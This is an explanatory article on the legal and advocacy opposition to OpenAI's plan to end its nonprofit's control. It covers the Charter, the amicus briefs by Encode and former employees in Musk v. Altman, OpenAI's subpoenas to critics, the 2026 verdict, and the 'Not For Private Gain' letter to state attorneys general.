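# Opposition to OpenAI's restructuring: the "Not For Private Gain" letter and the court briefs by Encode and former employees

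## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the plan to end its control, 2015 to December 2024

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. From 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit's board governed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for the nonprofit to hold shares in the business but no longer govern it. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and twelve former OpenAI employees opposed the plan in briefs they offered to the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In April 2025 a wider group of law professors, AI researchers, nonprofit organisations and former employees sent an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. All argued that OpenAI's own commitments required the nonprofit to stay in control. OpenAI revised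 the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October.

### The mission and the Charter

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, is a Delaware corporation whose articles of incorporation state its legal purpose. Since an amendment in April 2020, that purpose has been "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not "the private gain of any person", as Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes it. OpenAI calls this its mission. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

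Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, dates that wording to the founding in 2015, but the original certificate, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with the California attorney general, does not mention AGI. It states the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and open-sourcing it "when applicable". It already banned private gain. The founders also dedicated the corporation's property "irrevocably" to its purposes, and if the corporation closed, any remaining property had to go to another charity or to a government. The corporation had no shares, and under the bylaws the directors were its only members. The board therefore elected and removed its own directors, and no outside owner could object to its actions.

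The Charter, a separate document that OpenAI published in 2018, sets out the principles by which it pursues the mission. In it OpenAI declares that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legally enforceable duty to act for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. OpenAI also promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. It says it will try to build AGI itself but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve a good outcome.

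The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment applies that last idea. OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So it promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI planned to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and did not name anyone to judge whether a rival was value-aligned. A reluctant board would therefore have had considerable discretion to decide that no rival qualified.

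The Charter also gives some support to OpenAI's side of the later dispute. OpenAI wrote there that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over AGI's effects, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Its lawyers cited this sentence in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter defending the restructuring to the California attorney general. If the mission requires staying at the frontier, raising the money to stay there serves the mission.

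### The 2019 structure

OpenAI changed its structure to raise more money. OpenAI (2024) puts its cash donations as a nonprofit at $137 million, but by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, mostly for computing power. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI set up a for-profit company beneath the nonprofit and sold stakes in that company.

The nonprofit wholly owned a manager entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to govern the for-profit company. The for-profit was at first a limited partnership called OpenAI LP and later a limited liability company. Investors and employees held financial stakes in it, but the nonprofit's board ran it through the manager entity. The follow-up letter of May 2025, also titled Not for Private Gain (2025), calls this "full management control". This control went well beyond a shareholder's usual power to vote on directors and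 major transactions.

The operating agreement, the contract that governs the for-profit company, ranked the company's duty to the mission and to the principles of the Charter above "any obligation to generate a profit". This gave the Charter, otherwise a statement on a website, some contractual force. The agreement is not public, but OpenAI published excerpts. The same notice appears at the front of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for an affiliated company. The notice to investors there also states that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one. In a filing with the US tax authorities, OpenAI listed the control through the general partner and the priority of charitable purposes among the steps it had taken to protect its tax exemption.

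OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, with everything above it going to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who puts in $10 million has a cap of $1 billion. If that stake eventually returns $1.2 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $200 million. If it returns $900 million, the investor keeps all of it.

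This cap was high. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could together receive more than $10 billion before the cap limited their returns. It would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but OpenAI had that case in mind. It expected that success would bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. OpenAI negotiated caps investor by investor and expected later ones to be lower. However, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

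As a further safeguard, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. Another safeguard covered AGI technologies, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside backer, accordingly gave Microsoft no right to them.

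In 2019, the nonprofit moved some of its assets into the new company. In return it received a capped stake, in addition to its claim to all returns above the other holders' caps. OpenAI's lawyers maintain that an independent valuation showed this was a fair price. They describe these financial stakes as the nonprofit's principal charitable assets, but that description doesn't settle how to count its power to govern the company.

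In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and within days he was chief executive again. A partly new board followed. The board had legal control of OpenAI, but it could not sustain a decision that the staff opposed.

OpenAI had never promised to keep this exact structure. It wrote in its 2019 announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", but that it remained committed "legally and personally" to the mission. The later dispute was largely over whether nonprofit control was part of the implementation or part of the commitment.

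### The duties of a charity's directors and of a PBC's directors

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so Delaware's courts have held that its directors owe a duty to its charitable purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a corporation created for a limited charitable purpose "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning the corporation has no power to take it, even if the directors who approved it had nothing to gain personally.

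OpenAI's purpose is to benefit humanity, which cannot as a whole go to court to enforce that purpose. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in that state, where OpenAI keeps its assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could therefore challenge a decision by OpenAI's board. Because the board governed the business, the attorneys general's authority extended in practice to what the business did.

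Much depends on how a court would interpret the nonprofit's stated purpose. Courts in California and Delaware interpret articles of incorporation roughly as they do contracts. A California court will consider outside evidence, such as an executive's public statements, if it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. A Delaware court will do so only if the words are ambiguous. "Benefits all of humanity" is broad enough to leave room for dispute about its meaning, which is probably one reason OpenAI's opponents went through so many of its leaders' old interviews.

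A public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, is a for-profit company with shareholders and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Under section 365 of title 8 of the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit, with none taking priority. These provisions do not make the directors owe a duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Even if a PBC adopted OpenAI's mission word for word as its stated benefit, members of the public would gain no right to have it carried out.

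Courts would also give the directors wide latitude in striking the balance. As Morrison Foerster (2026) explain, a director's decision passes if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only large shareholders can sue over the balance. The Delaware Code section *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires plaintiffs to hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI was unlisted and valued at $300 billion in April 2025, so plaintiffs would have needed about $6 billion in shares. A nonprofit with a large shareholding would meet that threshold. But according to the May 2025 letter, no shareholder had enforced a PBC's public benefit in any reported case.

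The PBC form does give directors more freedom than an ordinary company would. In July 2026, in its first written decision on the question, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that PBC directors need not seek the best price for shareholders when control of the company changes hands. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) traces the ruling to the balancing requirement. A PBC board may thus put the mission ahead of money, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board was required to do so.

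### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published its plan on its website, though it said the board was still "evaluating" the structure. The for-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the for-profit for shares in the PBC, at a value determined by independent financial advisers. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

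OpenAI did not explicitly say that the nonprofit would lose control, but the planned division of labour implied it. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice described the first proposal as one that would remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities. The attorneys general would have kept their authority over the nonprofit, but it would have been a grant-making charity with a very large shareholding.

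OpenAI's main reason was that it again needed more capital than it had imagined. Large companies were by then investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to fund it but, at this scale, wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers later added that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that the money it did raise was conditional on the structure changing soon. The lawyers named no investors, but press reports also described recent investments as conditional on removing the profit cap.

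This is a fairly strong case for replacing capped stakes with ordinary shares, but a weaker one for ending nonprofit control, since a company can issue ordinary shares and still have a controlling owner. OpenAI's argument about control was shorter. It said the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That accurately described the 2019 design, in which investors had signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns.

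OpenAI's remaining reason was that the current structure did not enable the nonprofit "to easily do more than control the for-profit", whereas the plan would make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The nonprofit could already make grants, and had given about $10.3 million in its 2020 fiscal year and $2.6 million in 2023. But those sums were small compared with the value of the business, and the nonprofit might wait many years for profits above investors' caps, or never receive any. Under the plan it would receive shares, which it could sell much sooner.

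OpenAI also wrote that it now saw the mission as "a continuous objective", more than building one particular system. The 2019 safeguards had depended on a fairly definite event, the creation of AGI, after which the nonprofit would govern the technology. In the December post, OpenAI did not say who would govern AGI under the new structure, or mention the Charter or the promise to stop and assist.

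## The briefs in Musk v. Altman, December 2024 to May 2026

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had taken his donations for a nonprofit and then turned it into a business that enriched them. Opponents who were not part of that dispute filed briefs in his case because he had asked the judge to block the restructuring, and because members of the public normally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose themselves.

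They did so through amicus briefs, "friend of the court" filings by people who are not parties to a case. The judge may accept or refuse such a brief, and accepting it does not mean agreeing with it.

### Encode's brief

Encode, a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) on 27 December 2024. In it, Encode supported only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring. Its brief already cited OpenAI's new plan. Musk consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

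Musk sought a preliminary injunction, which would delay the restructuring until trial. In deciding whether to grant an injunction, a judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable harm without it, which side would bear the greater hardship, and whether it would serve the public interest. Encode addressed only the public interest. It had no inside knowledge of what Altman had promised Musk, and it drew most of its evidence from OpenAI's statements.

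Encode's brief first argued that the public has an interest in safe AI. It noted that Altman had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but added that people could worry about disinformation or lost jobs without accepting that risk. It also cited a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. OpenAI was unlikely to dispute any of this, and Encode still had to show that ending nonprofit control would make AI less safe.

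Encode relied mainly on the change in OpenAI's legal duties. OpenAI had told the US tax authorities that its mission was to build AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate [a] financial return". A public benefit corporation would have to balance the public benefit against its shareholders' interests. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally honour the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI had not explained how.

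Encode probably overstated the legal obstacle. Courts allow a PBC's directors latitude, so the directors could likely defend a choice to help a safer rival. But they would be equally free to refuse, and they would answer to shareholders who stood to lose a great deal if the company stopped competing.

Encode next cited a text message that Altman wrote in October 2022. He said OpenAI had seen no other structure that would raise enough capital and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". He added that the capped-profit arrangement "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI had published the message two weeks before Encode filed, in a post meant to counter Musk's lawsuit. Encode argued that the nonprofit's board could not keep the power to cancel equity after the restructuring.

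This was perhaps the best evidence in the brief, since it concerned a specific power and came from the chief executive. But Encode had only the message, not the unpublished operating agreement, so it could not show on what conditions the board could cancel investors' stakes. Employees held stakes too, and their support for Altman had defeated the board in November 2023, so there was reason to doubt that any board could use such a power in practice.

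Finally, Encode argued that the nonprofit's control over the companies developing AGI is itself a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not sell at any price. The "Not For Private Gain" letter later developed this argument in full.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell backed the brief but did not write or sign it. Encode (2024) quoted both in a press release of 29 December, but their statements were not part of the court filing. Hinton, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it tear up its promises when they became inconvenient "sends a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the board would be giving up the ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with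 it "its own reason for existing in the first place".

### The injunction ruling

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, as well as one from Delaware's attorney general. On 4 March 2025 she refused the injunction.

The main obstacle to an injunction was doubt about whether Musk would win. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust that legally bound OpenAI to use the money only for the agreed charitable purpose. The ruling put the donations at about $45 million, though reports of the later trial gave $38 million. Courthouse News reported that no contract or gift document set out any conditions, so Musk had to rely on emails from OpenAI's early days. The judge rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" it had sought his money on such terms, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. Law360's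 *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as writing that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

Encode's argument could not change this outcome, because the judge treated the public interest as also depending on whether a trust existed. If one did, preventing a breach of it would serve the public, but otherwise OpenAI had nothing to breach. Encode had argued that the restructuring would harm the public whatever Musk and the other founders had agreed, and the judge did not need to decide that.

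The ruling was not a clear win for OpenAI either. According to Local News Matters, the judge agreed with Musk that using the public's money to convert a nonprofit into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable harm". She offered to try the trust claim in autumn 2025, although she did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took her to mean that there might well be a trust and "a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan", but that she needed more evidence. That seems a fair reading, but the possible flaw was that the plan broke an agreement with a donor. She had not suggested that the mission itself required nonprofit control.

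### The former employees' brief

The former employees made that second argument five weeks later. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig offered the court a brief on behalf of Daniel Kokotajlo, Todor Markov, Jacob Hilton, Richard Ngo, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, William Saunders, Rosemary Campbell, Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry, Carroll Wainwright and Neil Chowdhury. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that most had worked in AI safety, alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or policy.

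The former employees wrote that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*. Encode had argued much the same from public documents, but the former employees could add what OpenAI's leaders had told staff. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, they recalled that executives had repeatedly stressed the structure's importance to the mission, and that the structure had helped OpenAI recruit.

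Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) describes one example, an all-hands meeting in late 2020 at which Altman reportedly told staff that the nonprofit's governance and oversight were critical to putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term financial gain. The former employees argued that ending the nonprofit's control would betray the employees and donors who had relied on such assurances. They also made a more defensible version of Encode's point about the stop-and-assist commitment, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI would have no motive to honour it.

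Their evidence bears directly on whether nonprofit control was part of OpenAI's commitment or only one way of carrying it out. If Altman told his staff in 2020 that nonprofit control was critical to safety, OpenAI could not easily present it in 2024 as a detail it was free to change. The evidence is weaker as proof of a legal promise, because OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update its structure, and a chief executive who calls an arrangement critical does not promise to keep it forever. The board did not owe its legal duty to the staff either. The 2020 meeting also could not help Musk prove what OpenAI had promised him, since it took place more than two years after he left.

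Markov attached his own three-page declaration, which was much harsher. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about OpenAI making departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company. Markov concluded that Altman had probably misled them about other things too, including whether OpenAI was sincere about the Charter. He wrote that the Charter had served as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealists and kept them there, but had put "no real check" on the company's growth or its pursuit of AGI.

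Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, which gave OpenAI a reason to question his motives. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, so his testimony went against his financial interest. His account of the non-disparagement agreements is first-hand evidence of how Altman dealt with staff, and he inferred his view of the Charter from that experience. That view is a little hard to reconcile with the brief. If the Charter had never restrained OpenAI, the nonprofit board's past record offered little support for keeping the old structure, and the case for it had to rest on what the board might do in some future emergency.

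OpenAI did not respond to the allegations about Altman. It replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same", and that a PBC was the structure of Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and of Musk's own AI company, xAI. The first point did not address the objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control of the business even if it survived. The comparison was a reasonable answer to anyone who thought that no PBC should develop AGI, but Anthropic and xAI had not begun as charities, so they had no charity's control to give up. OpenAI's more substantial argument was still about money. Reuters reported that the company had to complete the change by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round.

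Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief later that spring, in an order on motions to dismiss parts of the case. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She did not explain why she had treated Encode differently. OpenAI's lack of consent cannot be the reason, since it had opposed Encode's filing too.

The most likely explanation is that the two briefs reached the judge at different stages. When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a judge looks at evidence and must consider the public interest, which was the subject of Encode's brief. On a motion to dismiss, she assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim, so the former employees' new facts about meetings and recruitment could not help her. She had also already denied the injunction,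 where their argument would have been most relevant.

The content of the briefs mattered too. Encode used public material, such as its opinion polls, to support an argument about policy, while the former employees described events they had witnessed. Courts normally take such testimony from witnesses under oath, whom the other side can cross-examine, and Musk could still call the former employees as witnesses. The judge had not found that anything in their brief was untrue.

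### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI used the case to demand documents from its critics. A party to an American lawsuit can serve subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, on people outside the case. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

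Encode was one of them. In August, a sheriff's deputy also served a subpoena on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin published his account in October, and Goldman (2025) reported it along with OpenAI's reply in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin said he had waited to avoid distracting from SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode supported and that became law at the end of September.

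OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether Musk was involved. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a press report that the company also asked for any communications with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid to buy OpenAI that February. Calvin said no such documents existed. But OpenAI also requested his private communications about SB 53, including, by his account, those with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics "and imply that Elon is behind all of them".

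The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received similar demands. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. Instead, OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm the group with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general made their decision.

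Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He described subpoenas as a standard way to gather evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

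Kwon's reason is plausible for the questions about money. Encode had backed part of Musk's motion, and a judge might read its brief differently if Musk had paid for the group's work. When it filed, Encode had declared that only it and its lawyers had contributed money for the brief, but the declaration did not cover the organisation's general funding. Calvin's messages about a state transparency bill, however, seem unlikely to show whether Musk's donations had created a trust in OpenAI's early years. The court was also limiting OpenAI's search for evidence. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in late August a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further inquiry into Musk's takeover offer and any part Meta had in it.

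Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He believed Musk really was out to get OpenAI, but said the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Encode replied to the subpoena that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and by October OpenAI had not answered. Johnston had a more lasting problem with insurance. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), he said that every insurer he approached for legal cover had turned him down, and that at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with only a few staff will be more hesitant to file an amicus brief if doing so might lead to a subpoena.

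### The verdict and the appeal

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI and Microsoft's last attempt to avoid a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By then OpenAI had completed its restructuring, so Musk was asking the court to undo it. He also sought up to $150 billion from the two companies for OpenAI's nonprofit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

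After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and they found that by the time he sued in 2024 he had known of the conduct he complained of for longer than that. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

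The jurors answered only questions about timing. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which had been a toss-up in March 2025, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached that trust. The court also never ruled on the argument by Encode and the former employees that the mission required the nonprofit to keep control. The finding about timing does little to weaken that argument, because it concerned what Musk knew by 2021, and Encode and the former employees were objecting to a plan OpenAI announced in December 2024.

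Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). His prospects look poor because the question of when he learned of the conduct is factual, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge hinted at this difficulty. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

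## The "Not For Private Gain" letter, April 2025

On 17 April 2025, six days after the former employees offered their brief to the court, five of them joined a wider group in sending a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The group delivered a copy to OpenAI's board on the evening of 22 April, NBC DFW reported, and published the letter the next day. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* names three main authors: Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi of Encode; and Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

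Thirty-five people and two organisations signed the letter. Ten of the people, including Hedley, had worked at OpenAI, and five of those (Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry) had also joined the employees' brief. Three signatories were Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Most of the others were law professors or representatives of nonprofits.

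The group wrote to the attorneys general because they could enforce the nonprofit's purpose without relying on an agreement with any donor. Musk, in his lawsuit, had to show that his donations had created a trust, which the judge had called a toss-up. The attorneys general had also already shown interest. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had begun a review on 9 October 2024, according to Delaware News (2025), and Rob Bonta's office in California had asked OpenAI for information.

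By acting separately, the group also kept its argument apart from Musk. Bonta's office had just declined to join his lawsuit because it did not see how the action served the state's public interest, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Some signatories supported the lawsuit, but Hedley said in the Associated Press's *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* that others were "understandably cynical" about it because Musk ran a competing AI company. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort that did not involve Musk.

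A separate coalition of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. It mainly wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to receive fair value for whatever it gave up, whereas Hedley's group argued that the nonprofit should not give up control at all.

### The argument from the mission

The argument in Not for Private Gain has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one means to that end.
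2. The directors have a duty to advance this purpose, and the corporation has no power to do anything that clearly threatens it.
3. Control of a company that may build AGI serves the purpose better than anything the nonprofit could get in exchange.
4. The directors would therefore breach their duty by giving up control.

The articles of incorporation and the Charter both support the first premise. Brockman said in 2019, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." The second premise restates Delaware charity law. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise, which is largely a question of fact.

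The signatories relied heavily for that premise on statements OpenAI's leaders had made before they wanted to change the structure. When someone asked Brockman in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a PBC, he replied that it needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit". OpenAI had thus considered the PBC form, which it proposed adopting in 2024, and found it insufficient. Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, said in a statement accompanying the letter that leaders had described the duty to humanity as a legally binding promise enforced by the corporate structure.

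The signatories drew most on Altman's written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, he stated that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures that it remains focused on this long-term mission". He listed its features: a nonprofit parent with full control of the business, directors who owed their duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors without equity, capped profits, and AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. He added that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn these safeguards into obstacles.

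The question was a good one because Altman had told legislators that these features kept the company to its mission, and the December 2024 plan would remove most of them. Neither that statement nor his 2020 remarks to staff was a promise to keep the structure. But under the signatories' reading of the law, the board would have to show that the new structure served the mission better, and the need for more capital was only part of such an explanation.

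### The six safeguards

The signatories compared six safeguards under the existing structure and under the plan. They were fairly careful about what OpenAI had not yet disclosed, marking two safeguards as lost, one as lost by default, one as reportedly lost, and two as unknown.

The restructuring would definitely end the mission's priority over profit and the directors' enforceable duty to advance the mission. The attorneys general could enforce that duty against the nonprofit's board, but only shareholders could sue a PBC's directors, and the signatories expected shareholders to push for higher returns. In Booth's *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*, Stuart Russell, another signatory, compared the nonprofit's authority to an "off-switch" for the company and said OpenAI was proposing to disable it.

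The signatories overstated this somewhat. They ended by warning of a company "with legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns", but a PBC's directors only have to balance those returns against other interests. They also left out the nonprofit, a shareholder with a different incentive. It could sue to defend the mission if it chose to, although a lawsuit over how a board balances these interests is much weaker than the power to replace that board.

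OpenAI reportedly also planned to remove the cap on investors' profits, and the signatories feared "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. OpenAI had not announced whether most of the PBC's directors would be independent. Reports conflicted over whether Altman would receive equity, and he denied a rumour that he would get 7%.

Control of AGI would pass to the PBC by default. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit could decide how to use AGI for the public, for example by subsidising access or handing control to a government body. The signatories cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing ending the contract term that denied Microsoft rights to AGI. This safeguard was already weaker than Altman's testimony implied. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that, under the companies'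 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft could therefore have kept its rights to a system that met the Charter's definition of AGI. The term appears to have ended in April 2026.

OpenAI had not said whether the PBC would honour the stop-and-assist commitment, and the signatories pointed out that a PBC could easily drop it later without a reason connected to the mission. Altman himself had cited the ability to stop competing and assist another organisation as a benefit of nonprofit control. The signatories' worry was reasonable, since *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the commitment and mentions only periods when OpenAI may need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems.

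### Why no price could replace control

A charity may normally sell an asset if it gets a fair price. The signatories argued that a fair price was not enough here, because California's courts require charities to use their assets for the particular purpose for which they received them. Any new use must be consistent with that purpose, however desirable it is. ProMarket similarly argued that the nonprofit's primary purpose had been to control how OpenAI developed AI, and that a charity needs a court's permission to change its purpose.

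So the nonprofit would have to be able to do as much for the safe development of AGI with the money as with control. The signatories accepted that money can buy influence in principle, but argued that in practice no sum could now buy as much influence as the nonprofit already had over one of the world's leading AI companies. In any case, OpenAI proposed to spend the money on charitable work in fields other than AGI.

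They compared this to a nonprofit, founded to ensure that nuclear technology was safe and benefited humanity, selling its control of the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, to a company in 1943 so that it could pursue other charitable work. However much good that work did, the nonprofit would have abandoned its purpose just when control mattered most. The comparison is a good argument against turning OpenAI's nonprofit into a foundation for health and education. But the Manhattan Project had no close competitor, while OpenAI had several in 2025, so controlling OpenAI would not give the nonprofit control over AGI in general.

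Obsolete's reporter, who was otherwise sympathetic to the letter, raised the related objection that other companies could overtake OpenAI if it slowed down for safety. A truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding safeguards on all AI developers might therefore achieve more than one that controlled a single company. The signatories had no evidence that this was impossible, so "no price" is too strong as a general claim. Their argument was stronger against the actual plan, which included no such nonprofit.

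They also cited as legal precedent a 2002 dispute over the chocolate maker Hershey. A charitable trust that funded a boarding school for needy children held 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and its trustees wanted to sell that stake to diversify the trust's investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them. According to the signatories, the court found that even a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays to gain control of a company, would be inadequate.

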